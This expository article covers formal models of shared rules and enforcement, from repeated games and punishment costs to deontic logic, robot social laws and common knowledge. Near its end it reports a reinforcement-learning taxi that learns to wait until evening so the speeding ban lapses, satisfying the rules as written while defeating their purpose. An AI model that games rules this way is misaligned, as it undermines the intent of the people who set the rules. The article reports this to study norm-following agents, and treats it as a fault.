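# Formal models of rules, violations and enforcement in groups with shared norms

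## What a model of a rule-governed group contains

A formal model of a rule-governed group is a simplified mathematical description of agents who share a set of rules, sometimes break them, and sometimes punish one another for it. Economists, philosophers, political scientists and computer scientists build such models to find out when a group can keep its rules in force, especially without police or judges.

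Many groups have had a legal order without a specialised enforcement agency. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, give the examples of ancient Athens, medieval Iceland, the merchants of medieval Europe and gold-rush California before it had a state government. They argue that most economics and political science takes a law-enforcing state for granted, and so offers little help to anyone trying to establish legal order where there is none. They suspect that many aid projects for the rule of law failed because the planners paid too little attention to the systems of rules that people already had.

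*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) discusses two present-day cases. An eBay seller who cheats one buyer gets a bad rating and then loses trade with strangers. In villages in western Kenya, studied by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty, school committees in ethnically mixed areas put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees, and the schools had less money. Miguel and Gugerty argue that social sanctions work within ethnic groups but not across them, though Wolitzky notes that their model assumes this. A fuller model would derive it from who deals with whom and who hears about what, and would also predict which villagers contribute most.

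Computer scientists also have a use for the models. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that an AI system working among people needs a model of how rule systems work to learn their rules, which it will often have to do because the rules in force can differ from the announced ones. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) includes norms and legal systems among the institutions that could help people and machines cooperate.

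### The modeller's choices

A lakeside village might forbid nets during the one month of the year when the fish spawn, because a net set among spawning fish brings in a large catch and leaves fewer fish in that bay afterwards. A model of this village has to specify who belongs to the village, which acts are violations, who sees them, who punishes, what punishers lose by punishing, and what the members know.

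Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a group as a set of agents with one fixed set of rules that is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the rules, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. A trader who passes through the village each spring and has never heard of the rule about the spawning month is not a member in this sense, though he can still harm the village.

A rule sorts the acts open to someone in a given situation into violations and non-violations. For example, a ban on nets in the spawning month makes netting a violation, while line fishing and staying ashore are non-violations. A rule can exist even if nobody obeys it. A norm is a rule that members expect one another to follow and enforce, so a ban on nets that the elders announce and everyone ignores is a rule but not a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an influential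 account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which people prefer to conform to a norm provided they believe that others will conform and that others think they ought to.

These expectations distinguish norms from habits such as brushing one's teeth, which people do regardless of whether their neighbours do. A norm can also shape conduct when nobody is visibly following it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving Ik hunters went out alone to avoid sharing their kills, which makes sense only if they still expected others to demand a share.

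Writers define "rule" and "norm" differently. In *A Grammar of Institutions*, Crawford and Ostrom would call "households must not set nets in the spawning month, or else they lose their mooring" a rule. Without the "or else" it would be a norm, and without the "must not" as well it would be a shared strategy. Leaving the threat out of the definition of a rule is useful because a modeller can then vary the punishment while holding the list of violations fixed.

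A sanction is any penalty that someone imposes for a violation, from a cold look to a fine or expulsion. It matters who imposes it. If a household nets the bay where its neighbour fishes, the neighbour is the victim and may retaliate. If a household at the far end of the lake, which has lost nothing, refuses to sell the violator salt, that is third-party punishment. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) cites experiments in which many observers gave up some of their own payoff to sanction violations that had not affected them.

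Two published models differ in who interacts and who can break the rule. In *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011), two buyers deal every season with one seller, who may cheat either of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pair group members at random, one as the potential victim of a violation and the other as a bystander, and let an outsider decide whether to break the rule.

| Choice | Buyers and a seller | Victims and bystanders |
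|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Two buyers and one seller | Agents who can quit for a payoff of zero; potential violators stand outside the group |
| Which acts are violations | Those that a shared public institution classifies as wrongful | Those that a fixed set of rules classifies as violations |
| Who sees them | All three | The agents in that interaction |
| Who punishes | Both buyers, by refusing to buy for one period | The bystander, if she is of the type that punishes |
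| Cost of punishing | The value of the purchase forgone | A fee in every interaction for showing readiness to punish |
| What members know | The public classification, but not each other's private standards | The rules and payoffs, but not the share of punishers |

Each entry affects the model's results. In the model of victims and bystanders, the outsider complies whenever the bystander is a punisher, so effective punishment never has to take place, but being ready to punish still lowers punishers' payoffs in every interaction.

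A modeller could leave out enforcement by assuming that members dislike breaking rules. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held a similar view, that people absorb the values of their society from childhood until they want to follow its norms. The evidence for it is mixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what people say one ought to do is often a poor guide to what they do, and people pick up new norms quickly when they change jobs or groups, which is hard to explain if norms depend on a long upbringing. Hadfield and Weingast assume neither a state that punishes nor citizens who are inclined to obey, so they must also explain, within the model, why anyone would punish.

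### Two fishers and the threat of retaliation

Suppose only two fishers work the lake. If both keep their nets ashore in the spawning month, each gets 3. If both set nets, each gets 1. If only one sets nets, he gets 5 and the other gets 0.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individual interest working against joint interest. In a single season, a fisher does better by netting whatever the other does. He gets 5 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other does not. Both therefore set nets and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by complying. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only his own.

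If the two fishers meet every year, their future payoffs also count. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much a payoff next period is worth now. A low value can reflect impatience or the chance that one of the fishers will have left the lake by next spring. Experimenters usually rely on the second interpretation and end the game after each round with a probability that the players know.

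Let each fisher comply until one of them sets a net, and from then on set nets every season for good. Game theorists call this strategy Grim. Against a partner who follows it, a fisher who always complies gets 3 a season, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. If he violates, he gets 5 once and 1 in every season after that, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The threat deters him when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

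Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a discount factor of 0.4, complying is worth 5 and violating about 5.67, while at 0.6 complying is worth 7.5 and violating 6.5. The threat is credible because once the other man sets nets every season, holding back earns 0 and joining in earns 1. Both would be better off if they agreed to hold back again, but neither gains by doing so alone.

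Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, write the same threshold as g/(1 + g). Here g is the extra gain from violating when the partner complies, divided by the gain from mutual compliance over mutual violation. In the lake example, g is 2/2, or 1, so the threshold is again one half.

Meeting the threshold makes compliance possible but does not make it likely, because mutual violation in every season remains an equilibrium however patient the fishers are. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in prisoner's dilemma experiments. In the first round of the seventh game, 49 per cent of subjects cooperated where the discount factor was high enough to support cooperation, compared with 14 per cent where it was not. About half of the subjects therefore still defected where theory allowed them to do better.

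Part of the trouble is that the threshold doesn't take into account the payoff of 0 to a fisher who complies while his partner does not. If a fisher thinks his partner is equally likely to follow Grim or to set nets every season, he needs a discount factor of 0.6, according to Dal Bó and Fréchette's formula. Even in the experiments that met this stricter condition, cooperation averaged only 56 per cent. A proof that a compliant equilibrium exists is therefore weak evidence that a real group will settle on it.

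### Why a larger village has a harder problem

Grim can still work in theory when ten households fish the lake. Wolitzky shows that the discount factor this kind of threat requires does not rise with the size of the group, provided that everyone sees every act and that the gain from a violation and the loss from retaliation stay the same. But if one household breaks the rule, all ten go back to netting the spawning grounds, and nine of them suffer for something they did not do. *When Punishment Pays* gives this as the reason why reciprocity works in pairs but breaks down in larger groups, where nobody can retaliate against one defector without damaging cooperation among the rest.

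Households can instead punish the violator directly, by refusing to help him haul his boat or shutting him out of the smokehouse, while still observing the spawning month themselves. Suppose a violator gains 2, and each household that punishes him makes him lose 1 and loses 0.5 itself. The household's loss covers both effort and risk, since, as *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* points out, the punished person may hit back.

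| Households that punish | Violator's net gain | Total cost to the punishers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.5 |

The violator is indifferent between breaking the rule and following it if two people would punish him. If he is sure that three will, he keeps his nets ashore, and nobody punishes or is punished.

However, he has reason to doubt it. Once he has taken the fish, a household that punishes him is 0.5 worse off that season than one that stays at home. A fourth punisher adds nothing to deterrence, and a second only brings the violator's gain down to zero, not below it. A household can change the result only when exactly two others are punishing, and even then it would prefer that a neighbour did it instead.

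Economists call someone who enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it a free rider. A household that sets nets while the others hold back is an ordinary free rider. A second-order free rider follows the rules but leaves the punishing to others. In a village of ten households with one violator and three punishers, the other six obey the rule and enjoy the same protection as the punishers, without giving up the 0.5 that each punisher does.

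In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, that saving lets members who cooperate but do not punish do better than those who do both. Over time they replace the punishers, until too few remain to deter free riders. On the lake, losing one of the three punishers is enough to end deterrence. Punishers are replaced only if being one lowers a member's payoff, either because violations happen now and then and have to be punished, or because showing readiness to punish itself lowers the payoff, as in the model of victims and bystanders.

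A similar calculation applies to the two buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model. Suppose the price is 10, honest delivery costs the seller 5, and the discount factor is 0.9. Over two periods, a seller who is honest with both buyers earns 19. If he cheats one and only that buyer stays away in the next period, he earns 19.5, so a boycott by the victim alone does not deter him. If both stay away, he earns 15. Deterrence therefore depends on the buyer he did not cheat, who has to give up a worthwhile purchase to make the boycott effective.

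Complying and punishing are separate decisions, so a household may also do the reverse, secretly setting nets while joining in punishing others for it. *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem* (Heckathorn 1989) found that cooperation in punishing was surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in complying, and suggested that this sort of hypocrisy may help collective action get started. Real groups also notice members who don't help punish. The Turkana of Kenya rely on informal sanctions to get people to take part in warfare against other ethnic groups, and *How the Second-Order Free Rider Problem Is Solved in a Small-Scale Society* (Mathew 2017) found that they wanted second-order free riders, the people who leave punishing to others, to be punished too.

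### Incentives and logic

This arithmetic assumes that the households agree on what counts as a violation. Given the possible acts, the payoffs and what each agent knows, a modeller can use game theory to work out which patterns of compliance and punishment will last, but the modeller must already have classified the acts. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition, lets the modeller derive what follows from a set of rules and which acts break them. Suppose the village also requires every household to bring fish to a funeral. Someone dies in the spawning month, and a household that has caught nothing on its lines puts out a net. Whether this is a violation depends on how the funeral rule and the net rule bear on each other, and the payoffs don't determine that. But a proof that the household broke a rule does not establish that anyone will accept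 a loss of 0.5 to punish it. The modeller needs both theories, because three punishers deter a violator only if three households classify the same act as a violation.

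## Stating the rules in logic and deriving violations

To determine whether the household that put out a net for a funeral broke a rule, a modeller can write both village rules in a formal language, add the facts of the case and check whether a violation follows. Payoffs could not settle this question. Deontic logic offers several suitable languages. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, trace the field to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Standard deontic logic, which grew out of that paper, is the simplest system, and many later systems are attempts to repair it.

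### Obligation as truth in every ideal world

In standard deontic logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world. A world is a complete way things might go, and it is ideal if everyone in it does what they ought to do. If n stands for "the household sets nets in the spawning month", the ban on nets is O¬n, "it ought to be that the household does not set nets in the spawning month". This holds if n is false in every ideal world. A violation occurs when an obligation holds but is not met, which here means that O¬n and n are both true.

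Permission and prohibition need no further machinery. An act p is permitted if it is not the case that p ought to be false (Pp is short for ¬O¬p), so that p is true in at least one ideal world. It is forbidden if it ought to be false (Fp is short for O¬p). Two axioms do most of the work:

- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p is accompanied by q, and p ought to be true, then q ought to be true.
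- Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. This amounts to assuming that at least one world is ideal.

Another rule makes every logical truth obligatory, so the household is obliged to either set nets or not set them. This is harmless but odd. Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, consider a norm that nobody can violate useless because it gives nobody a reason to act.

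A more troublesome consequence of these principles is that if p logically implies q, then Op implies Oq. The textbook chapter *Deontic Logic* traces some of the field's classic puzzles to this inference. Suppose the village adds a rule that households that set nets despite the ban must use a wide mesh, which lets small fish escape. Anyone who sets a wide-mesh net sets a net. So if a violator ought to set a wide-mesh net, he ought to set a net, which the village forbids. In James Forrester's 1984 version, a murderer ought to murder gently, and it seems to follow that he ought to murder.

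### A constant for violations

In 1958 the logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed to define obligation by what happens when someone fails to meet it. He introduced a constant, written V here, and defined Op as □(¬p → V), which means that necessarily, if p is false, V is true. The ban on nets becomes □(n → V).

Anderson also assumed that V is avoidable, which implies the axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. If p were both, V would follow whether p was true or false, so V would be unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* calls this approach the Andersonian-Kangerian reduction, because the Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger made a similar proposal, with a constant for the demands of morality in place of V.

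The definition works better if V means only that someone has broken a rule. Whether anyone reacts is then a separate question, as it is in the models of the lake village. If V instead meant that somebody punishes the household, a household that netted at night and went unpunished would be a counterexample to the ban.

In 1988 John-Jules Meyer restated the idea in dynamic logic, which computer scientists had developed to reason about what programs do. In this logic, [a]V means that V holds after every way of carrying out the act a. An act is forbidden if every way of doing it leads to V, permitted if at least one way does not, and obligatory if every way of not doing it leads to V. The ban on nets becomes [set nets]V. Because Meyer's version separates acts from the states they lead to, a modeller can mark the states in which someone has broken a rule and attach further duties to them. For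 instance, [set nets]O(pay a fine) means that a household that has set nets ought now to pay a fine.

### Chisholm's paradox

Standard deontic logic fails for duties that arise from a violation. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man, here called Jones, who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. The four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Let h stand for "Jones goes to help" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming".

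| Line | Statement | In symbols | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jones ought to go | Oh | Given |
| 2 | It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them | O(h → t) | Given |
| 3 | If he does not go, he ought not to tell them | ¬h → O¬t | Given |
| 4 | Jones does not go | ¬h | Given |
| 5 | Jones ought to tell them | Ot | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 6 | Jones ought not to tell them | O¬t | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 7 | It is not the case that he ought not to tell them | ¬O¬t | Line 5 |

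Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. Rewriting line 2 or line 3 removes the contradiction, but makes one of Jones's duties a trivial consequence of another premise. If line 2 becomes h → Ot, it follows from line 4, because in classical logic a conditional with a false first half is true. If line 3 becomes O(¬h → ¬t), it follows from line 1. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes the same dilemma for many systems of this kind, in which the four statements either are inconsistent or fail some other plausible condition, such as independence.

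The duty in line 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which van der Torre and Tan (2003) define as one that is in force only if someone has violated another obligation. Most rules about sanctions have this form. The lake village example can be written in the same form as Jones's. A household ought to keep its nets ashore. It ought to be that, if it keeps them ashore, it pays no fine. If it sets nets, it ought to pay a fine. It sets nets. By the same seven lines, the household both ought and ought not to pay. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned from these rules could derive that every household on the lake owes a fine. A group that wants to fine violators and spare everyone else cannot state its policy this way.

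The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the proposed solutions by what they change: the obligation operator, the "if", the treatment of acts and agents, or the treatment of time. Adding time works well for fines. The household ought to keep its nets ashore before it fishes with them and ought to pay afterwards, so the two duties never apply at the same time. Meyer's logic can express this. But the rule about wide mesh applies while the household is netting, and Jones would have to tell his neighbours before he set out, so these cases need a different solution.

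### Chains of obligation and reparation

Governatori and Rotolo join an obligation and the duty that repairs its violation into a single norm. They write A ⊗ B for "A is obligatory, and if A is violated, B is obligatory and makes up for it". A chain can have any number of links. An invoice might require a customer to pay 100 by 1 June, failing that to pay 110 by 1 July (the price plus 10 per cent interest), and failing that to return the goods:

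pay 100 by 1 June ⊗ pay 110 by 1 July ⊗ return the goods

The order of the links matters, but classical logic cannot represent it. "A, or if not A then B" is equivalent to plain "A or B", so a customer who paid late with interest would count as having done as well as one who paid on time. Governatori and Rotolo call a situation ideal if nobody has violated the norm, sub-ideal if someone has violated it but carried out a reparation, and non-ideal if someone has met neither the original duty nor any of the reparations.

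| What the customer does | Status |
|---|---|
| Pays 100 on 20 May | Ideal |
| Pays 110 on 20 June | Sub-ideal |
| Pays nothing and returns the goods | Sub-ideal |
| Pays 100 on 20 June and keeps the goods | Non-ideal |

Village rules are rarely stated as chains, so the system has an inference rule for building them. From "A is obligatory" and "if not A, then B is obligatory" it derives A ⊗ B. In Jones's case, lines 1 and 3 give h ⊗ ¬t, which means that he ought to go and, if he doesn't, ought not to tell them he is coming. The duty to tell them if he goes remains a separate norm. It applies only if he actually goes, not merely because he ought to, so the step to line 5 is blocked. If Jones stays at home, the situation is sub-ideal if he keeps quiet and non-ideal if he tells them he is coming. He therefore ought to keep quiet if he stays at home, as most people would expect.

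The wide-mesh rule is written the same way, as "no nets ⊗ wide mesh". But the system sidesteps part of that puzzle, because its language cannot express that setting a wide-mesh net implies setting a net.

Paying 110 and returning the goods both count as sub-ideal, though the seller may much prefer the money. Governatori and Rotolo leave the ranking of sub-ideal outcomes to later work, so the three categories give little help in setting the size of a penalty. How much the new symbol adds is also uncertain. Lang (2020) proves in *A Reduction in Violation Logic* that a substantial part of the logic of these chains translates into classical modal logic, a family of older systems for operators such as "ought" and "necessarily". The chains are therefore partly a convenient notation, useful for contracts, where clauses about late or failed performance are common.

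A more philosophical worry is that people may treat a fine as a price. Governatori and Rotolo describe a reparation as a special kind of exception, which lets a person either comply with the norm or accept the sanction, but they insist that the original obligation stays in force. A customer who cares only about money will still see the sanction as an offer of a month's credit for 10. The logic records his violation but includes nothing that would make him care about it.

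### Exceptions and conflicts

In these terms, the funeral household ought to set a net, because that is its only way to bring fish, but it also ought not to set one. Neither norm has a reparation. Governatori and Rotolo count this as a genuine conflict because, whatever the household does, it will commit a violation that it cannot repair.

They contrast it with conflicts that are only apparent. Two norms that require opposite things do not clash if their conditions exclude each other, as with a ban on nets in the spawning month and a duty to net in the other eleven months. Such norms also do not clash if one of them has a reparation. If the village lets a household without fish bring grain to the funeral instead, the funeral norm becomes "net fish ⊗ bring grain", and the household can acceptably keep its nets ashore and bring grain. Setting the net would still be a violation with no reparation.

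The village could also decide that a funeral lifts the ban on nets. A household that nets for a funeral would then fall under an exception and would not violate the ban. Because of such exceptions, Alcaraz (2026) separates failing to comply from violating in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that learn to follow norms. Someone who acts against a norm fails to comply with it, but violates it only if no exception defeats the norm in that situation.

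Game-theoretic models start from a finished list of violations. With that list, they can calculate whether three punishers will deter a violator, but not whether the three should punish the funeral household, since the same net is a violation under the grain rule but not under the exception. Stating the rules in logic makes it possible to derive the list, and also to detect when the village's rules conflict so that a household cannot comply with all of them. Punishing a household in that position deters nothing, because every option it had was a violation.

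### Laws for societies of programs

Computer scientists adopted rules of this kind to stop programs from interfering with one another. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. One programmer could not write the code for all of them, and robots that negotiated at every corner would make little progress. A convention such as keeping to the right prevents head-on collisions without negotiation.

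They define a social law as a set of constraints, each forbidding agents to take a particular action under a particular condition. They test such laws on an idealised grid of n rows and n columns. Under the simplest law, every robot follows the same fixed, snaking path through all the squares. No robots ever collide, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot may need almost 10,000 moves to reach the square just behind it. A more elaborate law lays one-way lanes over the grid, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and prescribes how to move inside the blocks between the lanes. If there are few robots for the size of the grid and they can see their neighbours, a trip of t moves for a lone robot takes about t + 2n moves under this law. On the 100 by 100 grid, a 100-move trip would take about 300 moves, plus a remainder that becomes negligible only on large grids.

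Laws must restrict agents enough that they can rely on one another, but not so much that they cannot get anything done. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if an agent always has a lawful plan for getting from any state in a chosen set of important states to any other, and the plan is guaranteed to work as long as the other agents obey the law. Finding a useful law is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. The problem becomes tractable under certain restrictions, for instance when an agent's state consists of separate components and only a few laws apply to each. A designer needs to solve it only once, before the robots start to move, so a slow method may be good enough.

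All of this assumes that every agent obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge the assumption and ask how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) writes that the theory had neglected the stability of its laws. If each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational for an agent to follow. The lake village has the same problem, since a household that breaks the ban gains 2.

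### The lake as a diagram of forbidden moves

In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009) ask how many agents can ignore the rules before the rules stop working. This question covers the cases between full obedience and full self-interest. Their model is a diagram of states joined by transitions, each labelled with the agent who brings it about. A normative system is a set of forbidden transitions that leaves at least one permitted transition out of every state.

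Suppose three households, A, B and C, decide in turn whether to set nets in the spawning month. The fish can survive one household's nets but not two.

| State | Who decides | Nets stay ashore | Nets go out (forbidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start, no nets out | A | State 2 | State 3 |
| 2. No nets out | B | State 4 | State 5 |
| 3. One household's nets out | B | State 5 | Collapse |
| 4. No nets out | C | Season ends safely | Season ends safely |
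| 5. One household's nets out | C | Season ends safely | Collapse |

A safe season leads back to state 1 the next year, and a collapse is permanent. The village wants no possible sequence of moves to end in collapse. To test whether the rule achieves this when only some households comply, the modeller deletes the forbidden transitions of the complying households and keeps all the others. If all three comply, the only path runs through states 1, 2 and 4 to a safe end. If only B complies, A can move to state 3, then B to state 5, then C to collapse.

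At least two households must comply to protect the fish, and any two are enough. Ågotnes and colleagues call such a rule 2-robust. They define its resilience as the largest number of violators it can tolerate, whoever they are, which here is one.

Whether a rule works can depend on who complies as well as how many do. Ågotnes and colleagues give the example of four people at a conference who share one printer, two scanners and three computers. Two of them, a and b, both need the printer, and everyone except a needs a scanner. The rule is that anyone who holds everything they need must give it all up on their next turn. If a or b ignores the rule, the other may never get to print. The rule works if a, b and at least one of the others comply. Three compliers can therefore be enough, but the resilience is zero because either a or b can defeat the rule alone. If a goes home, the rule works when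 any two of the remaining three comply. On the lake, a household with a net big enough to ruin the spawning ground by itself would be in the position of a, so it would make sense for the village to watch that household first.

To check whether a given set of compliers is enough, the modeller in general has to consider every larger set as well, because extra compliance can defeat some objectives. If the objective is that some outcome should remain possible, another agent who starts to obey may close the only path to it. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that this checking problem is co-NP-complete, so again nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. For objectives like the village's, which concern what must hold on every path, the modeller needs to check only the given set.

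A drawback of resilience is that it can tempt households to break the rule. If the fish can survive one household's nets, each household may reason that it can be the one that fishes. The diagram shows how many households must comply, but the modeller has to go back to payoffs to work out whether that many will.

### Making violations impossible or leaving them open

Deleting a transition can mean either that a household could set nets but chooses not to, or that it can't set them. Making a violation impossible is called regimentation. For example, the village could lock all the nets in a shed for the month, just as a computer system can refuse a command from someone without the right password. Enforcement leaves the violation possible and attaches a sanction to it.

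Regimentation removes the need to detect or punish violations, so second-order free riding does not arise, although someone still has to guard the shed. Ågotnes and colleagues note that violations can be hard to detect and penalties hard to impose, for example across national borders.

However, regimentation requires control over what agents can physically do, and it suits only rules that the designer got right in advance. The funeral household would find the shed locked even if the village had meant to make an exception. Regimentation also means that contrary-to-duty obligations never apply, since no one can owe a fine for an impossible act.

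Violations can also be informative. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a system that monitors behaviour, assesses what kind of disobedience it has observed, and then chooses a response. It sanctions some disobedient agents but also logs their conduct as a sign that the rule may need reform. It sanctions trolls too, but doesn't count their conduct as a reason for reform. If a village had prevented violations by locking up its nets, it would not have learned that people were willing to break the ban for funerals.

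### Teaching a learning agent to respect the rules

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which acts bring the most reward. One way to make it follow rules is to add a shield, a supervisor that works out which acts are lawful and offers the agent only those. This is again regimentation. Alcaraz points out that an act that is lawful now may lead to a situation where every option is a violation, and that the agent then has to choose without having learned which option leads to the fewest further violations.

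Alcaraz's system, part of what he calls the Pinocchio pipeline, allows the agent to violate norms and notifies it when it has done so. The agent corresponds to Pinocchio, and a "judge" program corresponds to Jiminy Cricket. The judge contains models of several stakeholders, each with its own arguments about when a norm should be overridden.

One of his examples is an autonomous taxi that stops on the road to pick up a customer. The judge works through the case in steps:

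1. It turns the raw state into facts, such as "on the road", "is a taxi" and "there is parking within 40 metres".
2. It checks whether the taxi has failed to comply with a norm. Stopping on the road is forbidden, and the taxi has stopped.
3. It collects the stakeholders' arguments. The taxi company's model argues that taxis are an exception. The police model replies that the exception lapses when there is parking nearby.
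4. It works out which arguments survive. Nothing attacks the argument about parking, so it stands and defeats the exception, and the ban on stopping is back in force.
5. It sends the agent a score of −1 for the violation. Had the exception survived, the score would have been 0.

This score is in effect a numerical form of Anderson's V. A modeller could also add a norm requiring reparation, such as a duty to pay a charge after an unlawful stop. An agent that stopped unlawfully would then score −1 if it paid and −2 if it did not.

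The agent estimates future violations separately from future reward. It considers only the acts with the fewest expected violations, and from those it chooses the one with the highest expected reward. In the taxi example, stopping on the road has an expected reward of 100 and driving on at 70 km/h has 80, but each involves one violation. Driving to the parking area has an expected reward of 60 at 50 km/h and 40 at 30 km/h, with no violations at either speed, so the taxi drives there at 50 km/h. Alcaraz advises against subtracting a penalty from the reward instead, because a large enough reward could then outweigh any penalty, as in the example of the customer's month of credit for 10.

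Alcaraz tested the system on a 10-by-10 grid with three norms: no driving on the pavement, no speeding and no stopping on the road. After two million learning steps, the taxi earned 77 of the 79 points possible without a violation. It lost the other two because it could not detect when the morning was about to end. On a map with a short cut over the pavement, a more lenient version that allowed one expected violation took the short cut and earned more. These are small tests with hand-written norms. Elsewhere in the thesis, he extracts exceptions to known norms from data, which is a different task from learning unstated rules from the sanctions for breaking them.

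The agent is designed to put norms before reward, so, like Shoham and Tennenholtz's robots, it needs no reason to comply. It can still exploit the rules. In one version of the test, waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger, and a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, which lifted the ban on speeding. The taxi learned to wait until evening before picking anyone up, and then drove fast. It scored the maximum of 140.5 points without violating the rules as written. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and treats it as a fault.

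## Agreeing on what counts as a violation

In Alcaraz's tests, one judge program classified every stop the taxi made. On the lake, each household judges for itself, and it takes three punishers to deter a violator. When a household nets for a funeral, six neighbours might each privately think it broke the ban and still not punish it, for fear of being the only one. Each neighbour needs to know how the others classify the netting, and that they know how he classifies it, since they won't act unless they expect him to.

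### Knowing what the others know

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis defined common knowledge in terms of events that are evident to everyone at once. Suppose every household attends a meeting where an elder rules that the funeral net was a violation. The ruling is common knowledge in Lewis's sense because everyone has reason to believe that the meeting took place, and the meeting indicates to everyone both that the elder ruled against the net and that everyone has reason to believe the meeting took place. If the households reason alike, each can work out that the others know of the ruling, that the others know that it knows, and so on indefinitely, but none has to go through these steps for the ruling to be common knowledge.

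The economist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge mathematically in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). The modeller lists the possible states of the world and, for each agent, groups together the states that the agent cannot tell apart. An agent knows an event E if E occurs in every state that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. Let K(E) be the set of states in which everyone knows E. E is common knowledge in a state if that state belongs to every one of the sets K(E), K(K(E)), K(K(K(E))) and so on.

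Suppose that instead of calling a meeting the elder visits two households, North and South, in private, and sometimes misses one.

| State | Has the elder ruled against the net? | Whom he told |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Both |
| 2 | Yes | North only |
| 3 | Yes | South only |
| 4 | No | Neither |

In state 1 both households know of the ruling, but North does not know that South knows, because North cannot tell state 1 from state 2. In state 2 South has heard nothing and does not know whether there is a ruling. K(E) therefore contains only state 1, and K(K(E)) is empty. A public meeting eliminates states 2 and 3. Both households can then tell state 1 from state 4, so the ruling is common knowledge.

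### How many messages are enough

North and South might exchange messages to make up for the missing meeting. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that in one natural set-up no number of messages is enough. The payoffs below simplify his, but the argument is the same.

Suppose a violation occurs in one season out of five and only North can see it. If both households shun a violator, each gains 1. A household that shuns alone, or shuns someone who has not committed a violation, loses 2. A household that shuns no one gets 0. When North sees a violation, it sends a message by boat. South automatically sends back a confirmation, North automatically confirms that, and so on until a boat sinks, which happens on one trip in a hundred.

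1. If North sees no violation, it does nothing.
2. If no boat reaches South, there was probably no violation. The chance that there was one and the boat sank is 0.002/0.802, or about 0.25 per cent, so South does nothing.
3. If North sends a message and hears nothing back, either its own boat sank (a chance of 0.01) or South's did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). North's own boat is slightly more likely to have sunk, at 50.25 per cent, and in that case South does nothing. By shunning, North can expect at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51. It does nothing.
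4. If South receives a message, confirms it and hears nothing more, it faces the same odds about its own boat, and it does nothing either.

The same reasoning applies after any number of trips, so neither household ever shuns anyone. After two boats have arrived, both households know of the violation and North knows that South knows. Each further boat adds a level of knowledge but doesn't change what either household does. Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that a player who saw the number 17 on his screen would still hold back.

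A weaker condition than common knowledge is enough for punishment to work. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989), replace "knows" with "believes with probability at least p". An event is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. On the lake, a household loses nothing on average by shunning if the other household joins in with probability at least 2/3, since 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0. The households therefore need common p-belief with p = 2/3.

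A bell that each household hears 95 per cent of the time is enough for this. A household that hears the bell thinks it 95 per cent likely that the other heard it too, and can expect 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 from shunning. Messages by boat are far more reliable than the bell, but whatever number of trips the households treat as enough, one of them will think, when it has just reached that number, that the other is slightly less than 50 per cent likely to have reached it too. This problem would not arise without the automatic confirmations. If North sends a single boat and shuns, and South shuns if the boat arrives, North can expect 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97.

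The number of households that must join in also matters. If all ten are needed, a household that hears the bell can be only 63 per cent sure that the other nine heard it too, which is too low. If only three are needed, it can be almost certain that enough of the others heard. Having more punishers than it needs lets a group tolerate missed signals, but also gives each household a reason to leave the punishing to others.

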